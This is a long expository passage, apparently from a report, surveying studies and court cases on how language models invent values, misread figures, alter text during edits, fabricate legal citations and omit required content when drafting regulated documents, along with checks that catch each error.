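Inventing a value is one of several ways a model can handle missing information. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models three times each on 86 everyday tasks, with another model playing the user. For each run, a model judge identified the first missing fact that could change the result and gave the agent's first response one of five labels. The last column of the table applies those labels to regulated documents.

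| Label | What the agent does | Result in a regulated document |
|---|---|---|
| Asks and waits | Requests the information before writing anything that depends on it | No error, if someone can answer before the deadline |
| Proceeds and asks | Writes the content and requests the information | An invented value if nobody replaces the provisional content |
| Proceeds with flagged assumptions | Goes ahead without asking, but identifies its assumptions, placeholders or uncertainty | A flagged gap if it leaves a marked blank; a visible invented value if it enters a figure |
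| Proceeds with unflagged assumptions | Treats unsupported information as established | An invented value that looks like any other entry |
| Omits dependent content | Leaves the content out without asking or explaining | An omission |

The larger GPT and Claude models usually flagged their assumptions, while Qwen and Google's models more often left them unstated. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller who relies on public transport might book accommodation from a plan before finding out that it assumes they have a car. The tested models included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, so the evidence is more recent than Usman's. But assumptions are more acceptable in everyday advice than in a filing, and many users would prefer a reasonable guess about their holiday to a list of questions.

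Asking a model how it handles gaps is a poor way to find out. Song and colleagues gave 14 of the models a multiple-choice question about their typical behaviour, and in 62.1% of answers the models chose an option that involved flagging assumptions. In the tasks, the same models flagged their assumptions in an average of 35.5% of the runs where necessary information was missing. The judge's labels also contain some error. Across all the behaviours in the study, they matched the majority of three human annotators in 83.5% of the cases where a majority existed.

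A separate label in the study describes a finished document with explicit blanks for genuine unknowns, which is close to what a regulated document needs when its source record has gaps. Another label, "complete usable", applies to a document that is ready to use as it stands. The judge considers only form when assigning this label, so a document with an invented value in every slot could qualify.

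### Escape values

On social posts, escape values solved the problem for GPT-5.5 and nearly solved it for Opus 4.8, but Sonnet 4.6 still invented a reaction in 90% of trials and Haiku 4.5 in 58%. Among the open-weight models, only Gemma 4 26B invented reactions less often than in its prose answers, and it still did so in 60% of trials.

To prevent refusals in prose, Usman repeated the test on five open-weight models with constrained decoding, which lets a model pick only tokens that the form permits. The form permitted the escape value. Each model still invented a reaction in all 40 of its trials. The escape value appeared in 12 of the 200 completed forms, only in the field for the level of controversy. A typical one of these forms described the mood as positive, listed three themes, quoted a reply that did not exist, and then gave the level of controversy as unknown. The models could therefore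 generate the escape value, but the experiment does not establish why its probability stayed so low in the fields for sentiment, themes and the quote.

A developer who adds escape values therefore has to test whether the chosen model uses them. They are still worth adding, because without them a model has no correct way to complete a field it has no information for. For a suspicious activity report, the model's version of the form should include every "Unknown" box. This version does not have to match the form that FinCEN receives, so it can also offer an escape value in the few required fields that lack one, such as the filing institution's own taxpayer number. If the model enters "not supplied", the software can hold the report and ask the bank for the number.

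### Instructions

An alternative is to tell the model not to guess. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, November 2026), a pilot study, found that this worked very well. The study gave two models a short reference text and a three-part question, where the text usually covered only some of the parts. One question asked whether an overseas degree qualified for a course, what English test score the applicant needed, and whether an average of 70% was enough. Each model answered all 30 combinations of question and text five times.

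Several texts could also lead readers to a false conclusion. One said that a visa applicant had paid the UK's health surcharge and that family members were entitled to the same healthcare as the applicant, but did not say what the surcharge paid for. A reader could easily infer that healthcare would be free for the whole family. Mohammadi counted any claim about an uncovered part as unsupported, even if it was true.

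When told only that the text was reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims for 71% of the question parts that the text did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Mohammadi then added an instruction to answer only from the text and to say when it did not cover part of the question, and the rates fell to 0% and 6%. With a stricter model as judge, the rates were 85% and 93% before the instruction and 2% and 9% after it, so the large drop did not depend on the choice of judge.

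The first pair of figures may overstate how prone the models are to guess, because the models were not instructed to stay within the material. Adding outside knowledge about English tests may have been ordinary helpful behaviour. The instruction also had a small drawback. Llama 3.1 8B withheld an answer on 7% of the parts that the text did cover, which in a regulated document would leave a gap where the record has a fact. Most of the remaining errors misstated the source by making it stronger, as when a statement that "most programmes" require a score became an unqualified requirement.

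Usman's instruction test seems to contradict this. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment, and to say when they had no data on reactions. When the fields were required, the instruction made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or the two Gemma models, which still invented a reaction every time. Phi-4's rate of invention fell from 100% to zero because it entered null in every field, and Opus 4.8 resisted inventing reactions with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials, but that is enough to show a drop from 90% to 6%.

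The answer format probably explains the difference. Mohammadi's models answered in prose, so they could obey the instruction by adding a sentence. Usman's models had to complete a form with no place for that sentence, so they could obey only by breaking the form. Llama 3.1 8B, which was in both studies, followed the instruction almost perfectly in Mohammadi's and not at all in Usman's. When Usman tried the instruction on prose answers in an earlier version of the task, inventions fell from 39% to 4%, which agrees with Mohammadi's result. However, the tasks differed in other ways, and neither study reports testing the combination a developer would most want to use, a form with escape values and an instruction to use them.

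An instruction not to invent facts can also fail when the draft is prose. The models that Naik and colleagues tested wrote narratives and added events despite being told not to. Their case files had several suspects and long transaction histories, whereas Mohammadi's reference texts were a few sentences long. Naik's models were also older. Either difference could explain the result. Until someone tests current models on files of realistic length, a team drafting suspicious activity reports should not assume that an instruction will nearly eliminate inventions.

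Song and colleagues told two Gemma models to handle missing information in the way each did least often. The larger model's use of that response rose from 1.6% to 11.6% of runs, while the smaller model's stayed at 1.6%. When told to decorate the answer with symbols, both models did so more than 96% of the time. The test did not specifically ask the models to flag gaps, and it covered only one model family. Still, it suggests that an instruction about missing information may need more testing than one about layout.

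### Asking before drafting

Escape values and instructions help a model flag missing information, but the document remains incomplete. If the user has the information, it is better to ask for it. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2025) tested a procedure that separates the questions from the drafting. The researchers gave GPT-4o a document's requirements and a flawed first attempt by an imaginary user, and told it to list questions whose answers would fill the gaps. The researchers answered the questions, and the model then wrote the document. They tried this on fifteen short texts, five each of complaints to a landlord, contracts of sale, and employment contracts based on a fixed template.

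In 14 of the 15 cases, the questions covered everything missing. In the other, the model overlooked that the date of a sale may differ from the date of delivery. The researchers found no invented facts in the finished documents, but they counted only entirely new facts and allowed elaboration. One tenant had written only that a water leak had ruined their computer, and the model added that the computer was essential to their personal and professional activities. Lauritsen and Westermann call this a possible embellishment. In a court claim it would be an invented value, because the tenant never mentioned using the computer for work and would have to answer for the statement.

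Only one of the five employment contracts complied with its template. The model asked about details that the template had already fixed, such as the number of seminar days, and then altered the fixed wording to match the answers. Asking too many questions can thus cause errors too, though different ones from asking too few. When a form has prescribed wording, the model should be allowed to ask only about the fields left open.

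The researchers answered every question, so the experiment did not test what the model would do if a user replied "I don't know". That reply is common in regulated work, and a harness needs to convert it into an escape value or a flagged gap before drafting begins. The experiment also did not test whether a model asks questions without being told to. Song and colleagues found that models selected "asks both before and after the first draft" in 91.4% of their answers about typical behaviour, but asked at both points in only 15.9% of tasks on average. A developer who wants questions before the draft should make them a separate step, as Lauritsen and Westermann did, rather than leave the timing to the model.

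Some values can be filled in without a language model. Lauritsen and Westermann argue for combining models with older document automation, in which ordinary software asks set questions and inserts the answers into fixed slots. Such software can copy a customer's taxpayer number from a database. If the database has none, the software can leave the field empty or tick "Unknown", depending on the form's rules. The model then writes only the narrative, where it could still call Dana Reyes a caterer, but a reviewer would have far fewer places to check.

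## Misstating sources: wrong figures, altered text and false citations

A language model can get facts wrong even when the source record contains everything it needs. It may misread a supplied figure, change text that the user only wanted rearranged, or cite a court decision for something the judge never wrote. A reviewer can catch each of these errors by comparing the draft with the original, though the best way to compare them depends on the kind of error.

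### Misreading supplied figures

In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested how accurately three chatbots read Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. They used the chatbots' public web versions between 2 April and 18 May 2026. One part of the test has 902 narrow questions about 240 files, such as which entry in a slide's table has the highest score. The other has 120 professional tasks based on 64 files from 12 industries, including company filings and spreadsheets. Experts split the reference answer for each task into separate claims, about 45 on average, and three model judges voted on whether the chatbot's answer contained each claim.

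| Claims correct (%) | GPT-5.5 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow questions, Word | 68.7 | 91.5 | 55.3 | 78.6 |
| Narrow questions, Excel | 72.6 | 71.1 | 61.0 | 45.9 |
| Narrow questions, PowerPoint | 85.9 | 86.6 | 64.9 | 68.3 |
| Professional tasks | 59.3 | 56.8 | 45.7 | Not tested |

Shaik and colleagues write that all three chatbots beat the annotators on every file type, but the paper's figures support this only for Claude Opus 4.7. The annotators are also a weak standard, since they read each file once and had general office skills rather than professional expertise.

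Extra reasoning time made almost no difference on the professional tasks. GPT-5.5 Thinking scored between 59.1% and 59.8% at four reasoning settings, although the highest setting used about twice as much computing as the lowest. The best configuration, a more expensive version of GPT-5.5, scored 63.1%.

The chatbot scored 59.3%. A claim fails if the answer misstates it or leaves it out, so the other 40.7% may not all be misstatements. The researchers read a selection of failed claims and found four recurring problems, but they don't report how common each one was.

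- Some chatbots lost or mixed up values when a task involved several documents. One entered "N/A" for the previous year's figures, which the company's proxy statement clearly gave.
- Some reported values that were not in the source. One gave a company's revenue as $2,949 million when its annual filing had $2,977 million.
- Some ignored the prescribed method. One used the requested revenue formula but added 4% annual growth that nobody had asked for.
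- Some made errors in arithmetic or ratios. One divided $945 million of cash flow by $16 billion of revenue instead of the $1.76 billion of deferred revenue that the task specified. The result was about 6 cents per dollar when it should have been 54.

The paper calls the wrong revenue figure a "value hallucination". In a regulated document, both that figure and the "N/A" misstate the source, because the record contained the right values. The added growth and the wrong divisor come from misapplying rules.

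### How one wrong figure spreads

The revenue error was only $28 million, or 0.9%, but the task was to value the company from five years of forecast cash flows, and each year's forecast starts from the year before. The table shows how the error could spread, assuming revenue growth of 5% a year, revenue of $2,900 million in the previous year, and costs of $2,800 million. These three assumptions are illustrative and do not come from the benchmark.

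| Figure ($ million unless marked) | From 2,977 | From 2,949 | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the base year | 2,977 | 2,949 | −0.9% |
| Revenue after five years | 3,799 | 3,764 | −0.9% |
| Profit in the base year | 177 | 149 | −16% |
| Growth on the previous year | 2.7% | 1.7% | −36% |

Multiplying the revenue figure by a growth factor keeps the error at 0.9%. Subtracting from it makes the relative error much larger, because the error is still $28 million but the result is smaller. A revenue figure that looks nearly right would therefore badly mislead a reader who cares about profit or growth.

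Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error, because every figure in the third column is calculated correctly from the wrong revenue. Shaik and colleagues also count each affected claim as a separate failure, so one misread number can lower a chatbot's score several times.

Value tracing can find misread numbers. The drafter records the document, page and line each figure came from, and a reviewer or a program checks the figure against that source. A calculated figure needs its formula and the location of every input. ICH's requirement to cite tables and study numbers throughout a nonclinical summary makes tracing easier.

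A simple text search would have caught the $2,949 million, because that number does not appear in the relevant part of the filing. It would have missed the $16 billion, which is a real figure for the wrong item, so the program or reviewer must also compare the label, unit and period. An "N/A" gives no figure to trace, so someone has to search the record for the value that the draft reports as unavailable.

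Newer models still do poorly on a different test of spreadsheet work, GDP.xlsx, whose scores appear on a leaderboard with Surge AI's *DAYJOB*. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 30.3%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 22.9%. These scores suggest that it is too early to give up tracing, though they don't show that chatbots have become worse since May, because the two tests use different tasks.

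### Altering text during editing

A regulated document usually goes through many edits after the first draft, as colleagues reorder sections, merge tables and convert units. A language model often makes such an edit by regenerating the whole file, and it can change passages unrelated to the request.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures the errors models introduce when they edit documents. The Microsoft researchers collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and wrote pairs of instructions in which the second should undo the first. For example, one instruction tells the model to split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, and the next tells it to merge those files back into one in date order. If the model makes no mistakes,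 the final ledger matches the original, so nobody has to write a reference answer.

Each model made 20 edits in a row, or ten round trips, and started each edit in a new session with the previous result. After every round trip, software compared the document with the original:

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

Here s is the original, ŝ is the version after k edits, and sim is a similarity score from 0 to 1, which the paper gives as a percentage. The researchers wrote a separate similarity function for each field. The recipe function extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply. A model could get a perfect score by leaving the document unchanged, so the researchers also checked that the models had attempted the edits.

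All 19 models lost content. The table gives the scores of six of them, and the last column shows how many runs included at least one round trip that lowered the score by ten points or more.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55 |
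| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96 |

The first three models lost an average of 25% of the content, the figure in the paper's abstract. Large losses in a few round trips caused about 80% of the damage, and between them the models often reproduced the document almost perfectly. A reviewer who finds one or two edits clean therefore learns little about the next one. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after twenty.

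Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest models mostly kept the right number of items but changed what was in them. Those changes are harder to notice because counting the entries in a ledger, for example, won't reveal that an amount is wrong.

Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. A 100-page nonclinical summary is longer than either. Removing irrelevant files from the prompt raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Tools for reading and writing files and running code did not help the four GPT models the researchers tested with them. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% with tools, partly because the models often rewrote files themselves when they could have used code to make a precise change.

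The 25% figure is not a forecast for a typical regulated document, because the benchmark's edits often restructure the whole file and no one checked the result between edits. The researchers found restructuring harder for models than local changes to wording. In a later Microsoft post, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, they call the benchmark a stress test. They say their harness was simple and that commercial products can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. That is plausible, but the post gives no measurements from such a product.

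The post also doesn't add results for newer models. The most recent ones in the study are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their developers have since replaced. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so current models may well do better, but how much better is unknown.

Document comparison catches altered text whichever model made the edit. After a local change, software can mark every difference between the old and new versions, and a reviewer can reject any that were not requested. After a reorganisation, an ordinary comparison marks nearly everything, so the software needs to extract each study or transaction from both versions, match them by number or date, and list any whose details differ. Asking a language model whether the two versions have the same content is a poor substitute. Laban and colleagues tried general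 similarity measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, and these explained at most 25% of the variation in the team's own scores.

### False citations

Court filings depend on earlier decisions and statutes, which are outside the client's file. A citation can be false because the authority does not exist, the quotation is invented, or a real authority does not support the claim. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that LawDistrict, which sells legal forms online, analysed 3,609 recorded errors. Citations of non-existent cases accounted for 53%, false descriptions of real cases for 26% and false quotations for 20%. False descriptions take the most work to find, so their true share is probably higher.

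*Leasing Attorney Sanctioned for Using Fabricated Evidence Generated by AI* (Demby, 2025) reports that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, were fabricated. The lawyer had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and had not read the cases. The court fined him $10,000, according to *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State’s First Published Opinion* (McGuireWoods, 2025). False citations have also appeared in an April 2026 filing by the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell and in reports from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. In one ENISA report, 26 of the 492 footnotes were faulty.

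*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, shows how a false citation can survive a correction. On 22 January 2026 the plaintiffs filed a brief with fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The defendants pointed these out five days later, and the next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using generative AI and filed a corrected version. The judge found that the lawyer had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis".

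For instance, the corrected brief said Delaware courts recognise that fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act in another's interest) almost always have financial interests aligned with the organisations they serve. It still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real decision about the use of company money for personal benefit, but that decision doesn't contain this principle. Deleting the quotation marks made the error harder to find, because a reader can search a decision for quoted words but not for a paraphrase.

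The lawyer then told the court that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced", but the second claim was wrong. On 13 November the court fined him $2,500, according to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026). He was a senior partner who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and he had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The court spared the firm because it had trained its staff and had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, although the policy had not stopped the brief from being filed.

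Asking the model to correct its errors can also fail. A court ruling quoted on Spill describes a lawyer named Wilkins, whose law clerk found false quotations in a brief that Claude had drafted. Wilkins asked Claude to correct them, and it produced new false ones, which he filed without checking. Kumar, the lawyer whom the English tribunal struck off, had done much the same. Neither account makes clear whether the model had the text of the decisions when it made the correction, and without that text it could only generate another plausible quotation.

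Government lawyers make these errors too. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a US federal prosecutor who filed fabricated quotations and misstated what courts had held. He told the court that he had filed a draft by mistake and did not mention AI. The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility found that he had intentionally violated his duty of candour.

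Three checks together cover the three kinds of false citation:

| Error | Check that finds it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The authority does not exist | Look up the citation in a legal database | A real case with a false quotation or description |
| The quotation is false | Search the decision for the exact words | A false paraphrase, or a real quotation out of context |
| The authority does not support the claim | Read the decision and compare it with the claim | A subtle point of law that the reader misunderstands |

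Software can do the first two checks quickly, but *Perconti* would pass both once the quotation marks were removed. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) had to check more than whether the cases existed when it reviewed IBSpot.com's motion to dismiss. It found eight places where the lawyers had cited authorities that did not support their claims, came from irrelevant jurisdictions, or were misquoted.

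Models can also misquote documents in the case file. According to Charlotin's database of court decisions, a lawyer in *Mortazavi v. Booz Allen Hamilton* used AI to draft a motion that misquoted the complaint in the same lawsuit. Searching the complaint, rather than a legal database, would help catch this kind of error.

### Why a count of cases is not an error rate

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known list of court cases with AI errors. It had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a software vendor. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. He notes that the list does not cover all fake citations or all use of AI in filings.

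Other lists count cases by different rules. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 cases in October 2026, counting suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. In Canada, Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports 284 decisions up to 4 November, 230 of which involved non-existent cases.

The number of cases on such a list depends on three things:

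N = F × r × d

The number of cases on the list, N, equals F × r × d, where F is the number of filings people drafted with AI, r is the share of those that contain a false citation, and d is the share of the false ones that someone detects and records. The error rate is r, but the list gives only N. A case reaches the list only if an opponent or judge notices the error, the court mentions it in a decision, and the person who keeps the list finds that decision. If the parties settle first, the error may never be recorded.

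The number of AI-assisted filings, F, has probably grown fast. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of 127,518 complaints, the documents that open civil lawsuits, in four county courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the estimated share of lawyers' complaints with signs of AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. These estimates are uncertain. On one sample, changing one detector's threshold raised the share it flagged from about 10% to about 98%. But if AI-assisted filings grew sixfold while recorded cases doubled, and d stayed the same, the error rate would have fallen by two thirds.

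Even the trend in the count is hard to interpret. Legal Reader describes the problem as accelerating, because Charlotin's list had 574 American cases for the first half of 2026 and 526 for all of 2025. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports research that found a worldwide fall in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both could be true if cases peaked early in the year. The fall might mean that lawyers check more carefully, or that judges no longer write about every false citation.

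The lists also cannot show who makes errors most often. People without a lawyer account for 60% of the American cases in LawDistrict's analysis and 83% of the Canadian decisions that Droit-inc describes. To compare their error rate with lawyers', a researcher would need to know how many AI-assisted filings each group made.

Measuring an error rate requires checking every item in a defined set of drafts or answers. The 26 faulty footnotes in the ENISA report are 5.3% of its footnotes, but one document may not be typical. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that use retrieval. Those tools are older than the models of late 2026. To get a current figure, a law firm would have to sample its own drafts, including those that nobody has complained about, and read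 every authority they cite.

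## Leaving out required content

A draft can be unfit to file even when every sentence is accurate, because something required is missing. The narrative about Dana Reyes left out her question to the teller and the deposit she attempted on 14 May. Each omission has three possible causes. The model may have left out such details because the bank's instructions didn't mention them. The teller's note may have been in a file that the search missed or the agent never opened. Or the note may have been in the prompt, but the model didn't use it.

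To find out why a draft left out required content, a developer needs a log of everything that went into the prompt. The fix depends on the cause, since an unlisted requirement has to be added to the list, while a better search is needed if the relevant file was never opened.

### Requirements that nobody gave the model

Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. During an inspection in October 2025, the company told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. The inspectors found that it had distributed drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specification. According to the FDA's warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026),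 the company said it did not know this was legally required because the AI agent had never told it.

In the letter, the agency treats Purolea's failure to review the AI-generated documents as a violation in itself. If the company resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit (the staff who approve procedures and batches) must review and clear anything an AI agent produces. The agency therefore permits AI drafting. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) cites an attorney who made the same point.

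The published letter does not name the AI agent or describe what Purolea asked it to do. A model can write a good procedure for mixing an ointment without mentioning validation, because the user has not asked what else the law requires. Quality Digest argues that the real problem was Purolea's lack of a functioning quality unit, not AI. The inspectors also found insects and filth in the plant, and the company had not tested its finished products for microbes. The lack of a quality unit convincingly explains these wider troubles, and also why nobody noticed the omission, since a competent unit would have known about validation. According to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), the letter was the fourth from the FDA to mention AI. Four letters are too few to show how often such omissions occur.

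Contract drafting provides more systematic evidence. Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, asked four inexpensive models to write 22 types of clause for contracts with businesses, consumers and governments. The prompts targeted 34 ways in which a clause can fail. Three model judges scored each clause from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or likely to end in litigation) on nine dimensions, and the clause's overall risk was its worst score:

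R(x) = max s_d(x)

Here s_d(x) is the score of clause x on dimension d. An average would have let good grammar offset a missing exception.

Only 23.9% of the clauses were ready to use. Another 36.3% scored 3 (ambiguous or prone to risk), and 22.9% scored 4 (problematic or potentially unenforceable). GPT-5.4 Nano had the fewest clauses scoring 4 or 5 (12.8%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite the most (27.9%), with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 Flash in between. Many of the faults were omissions in fluent text. GPT-5.4 Nano limited a provider's liability to the fees paid but left out the usual exceptions for fraud, breach of confidentiality and intellectual property infringement. Qwen 3.5 Flash wrote that the parties would resolve disputes "appropriately", without naming a governing law, a court or an arbitration procedure.

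The levels also reflect vague and unfair terms, so these percentages are not omission rates. The paper gives the number of clauses as 8,956 in one place and 8,869 in another, and calculates the percentages from the smaller number. People reviewed about 10% of the outputs, but the paper does not report how often they agreed with the judges. The study isn't tied to any one country's law, so it is often a matter of opinion whether the law required a missing exception.

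European compliance documents come with firmer requirements. In *From Regulation to Implementation*, Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026) had five models draft two of them, 400 times each. One was part of a battery passport, a digital record of what a battery contains. An industry body publishes a template for it. The other was a data protection impact assessment, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for high-risk uses of personal data. Article 35(7) sets out the required contents in four general paragraphs, but there is no standard form.

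The models included nearly all ten required fields of the battery passport, however much guidance the prompt gave. In the impact assessments, they always listed the risks and the categories of data, but on average they included compliance mechanisms less than half the time. Some models also often left out how long the organisation would keep the data, or the risk remaining after safeguards. Bücheler and colleagues suggest that Article 35 alone does not give a model enough structure, and that the prompt may need requirements from elsewhere in the GDPR. A bank or drug company could have the same problem if it pastes in only the article that names the document.

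### Passages that the search missed

Even a complete list of requirements does not help if the evidence for them never reaches the model. An agent may not open the file that contains it, as when Muse Spark 1.1 never read the addendum on contract lawyers' fees. In a retrieval system, the evidence is usually missing because the search ranked other passages higher.

Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan (2026), in *CA-RAG*, studied this problem in data-sharing agreements for health, education and finance. Ordinary retrieval selects passages close in meaning to the request. For a section on transferring data to third parties, it tends to return general passages about data sharing. It can miss the rules on passing data onwards, reporting incidents and deleting data, because those rules use different vocabulary.

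The researchers' method adds the missing vocabulary to each section's query before the search. It appends up to three terms from a formal outline of what such agreements contain, and up to three rules from a network extracted from policy documents, such as "recipient agency requires incident response procedures".

To test the search without drafting, the researchers pooled the top 20 passages from both methods and labelled each one by hand as relevant or not. With six passages per section, ordinary retrieval found 54.0% of the relevant passages in the pool and the expanded query found 59.5%. The improvement was small, and about four in ten relevant passages still did not reach the model. With nine passages per section, the figures rose to 86.5% and 91.9%.

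Retrieving more passages is not a simple solution, however. When Llama 3.1 8B drafted finance agreements from nine ordinary passages instead of six, its score on a combined measure of compliance fell from 0.66 to 0.58. With the expanded queries it fell only from 0.67 to 0.65. Relevance is also not the same as coverage, which the paper measures separately:

coverage = mandatory clauses with at least one supporting passage ÷ all mandatory clauses

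If an agreement has ten mandatory clauses and all six retrieved passages support the same two, every passage is relevant but coverage is 20%. The expanded queries covered fewer mandatory clauses than the ordinary ones in finance, but more in healthcare. The method's performance depends on how well its outline and rules match the available documents.

Another variant kept the ordinary search and put the extra terms and rules into the drafting prompt instead. Its agreements contained 78.7% of the expected clauses, compared with 77.8% for the expanded search and 75.9% for ordinary retrieval with no list. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each clause was present, and its estimates differed from a manual assessment by 2.6 percentage points on average, so the order of the three is uncertain. The models were also small and old. This variant still illustrates a risk in asking for every clause. A model can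 write a clause on cross-border transfers because the prompt asks for one, but if the search never found the organisation's policy on transfers, the model has to invent the details.

### Material that never reached the draft

The most detailed study of omissions in a regulated document is *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, published in September 2025. It evaluated AutoIND, a drafting tool that then used GPT-4 Turbo, on two applications to test new drugs in people. Staff at the drug company Takeda had written both applications by hand, and the FDA had cleared them. AutoIND drafted new nonclinical summaries from the original study reports, 61 files (18,870 pages) for one drug and 58 files (11,425 pages) for the other. A regulatory writer and an engineer had tuned the prompts on five reports from each application, and the researchers left those reports out of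 the quality assessment.

AutoIND produced the first drafts in a measured 3.7 and 2.6 hours. Takeda's writers estimated about 100 hours for each by hand, which implies a reduction of roughly 97%. The comparison covers only the first drafts, which were three to five times as long as expert-written ones and needed reordering in 60% to 70% of cases. The study did not measure how long that editing would take.

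One regulatory writer with at least six years' experience scored the drafts from 0 to 3 on criteria in seven categories. The drafts for the two applications earned 69.6% and 77.9% of the available points. Correctness was above 89% in every part of both applications, but completeness in the toxicology summaries was 32% for one drug and 59% for the other. The paper reports that 35% of summaries lacked essential elements of study design, such as the number of animals in each group, the dosing schedule or the liquid that carried the drug. It does not give the total number of summaries. Each application had only three written summaries, so the 35% presumably refers to the shorter accounts of individual studies within them.

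A high correctness score did not rule out serious mistakes. AutoIND reported that effects increased with dose in studies that showed no such relationship, gave the onset of an effect as 11 hours instead of 7, and wrote "increased" where the source had "decreased". It also assigned a no-observed-adverse-effect level (the highest dose at which a toxicity study finds no harm) to experiments on cells or tissue. Regulators use this level when judging a safe starting dose for people.

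The paper nevertheless reports no critical regulatory errors. It had defined a critical error in advance as a misrepresentation or omission likely to change how a regulator interprets safety, efficacy or compliance. Its examples were an incorrect no-observed-adverse-effect level and the omission of mandatory dose-formulation analysis, the laboratory check that animals received the intended concentration of the drug. AutoIND made both errors, and it left out the dose-formulation analysis every time Good Laboratory Practice required it.

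The finding of "no critical errors" is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of a critical error. The expert panel judged that no single error would necessarily prevent a regulator from accepting the application, so the assessor may have applied a narrower test than the written one. But the paper also describes the omissions as making the documents unsuitable for submission. The finding is therefore not evidence that the drafts were free of blocking errors, and by the paper's definition they had several.

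All eight authors came from Weave, which makes AutoIND, or from Takeda, and the two companies paid for the study. The Weave authors own shares in Weave. These interests are a reason to be careful with the headline figures, though the same authors reported the omissions in detail.

The two kinds of omission probably had different causes. An item missing every time suggests a systematic fault, such as a prompt that didn't include it. The missing group sizes and doses are more likely to have been available, because the same drafts included buffer recipes and equipment specifications from the study reports. AutoIND covered methods at length and results too briefly, so simply asking for a shorter draft might have removed even more required facts.

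When a prompt is very long, a model can also report that supplied information is missing. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models about a fictional world whose facts were all in the prompt. Recall was almost perfect up to about 64,000 tokens. At about 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 answered between 67% and 87% of questions correctly, depending on how the text was laid out. In one layout, three quarters of its wrong answers were statements that it had insufficient information. In a regulated document, such an answer would look like a flagged gap in the source record, so a reviewer should search the record before accepting that a fact is unavailable.

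### Too many instructions at once

Models follow a smaller share of instructions as the list grows, so putting every requirement in the prompt may not prevent omissions. IFScale, a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, tested whether 20 models could write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), the best model included only 68% of the words when there were 500, and at high numbers most errors were omissions. Some models, such as o3, were nearly flawless up to a threshold and then declined quickly, while others declined steadily from the start. At 150 to 200 instructions, the models broke later ones noticeably more often than earlier ones.

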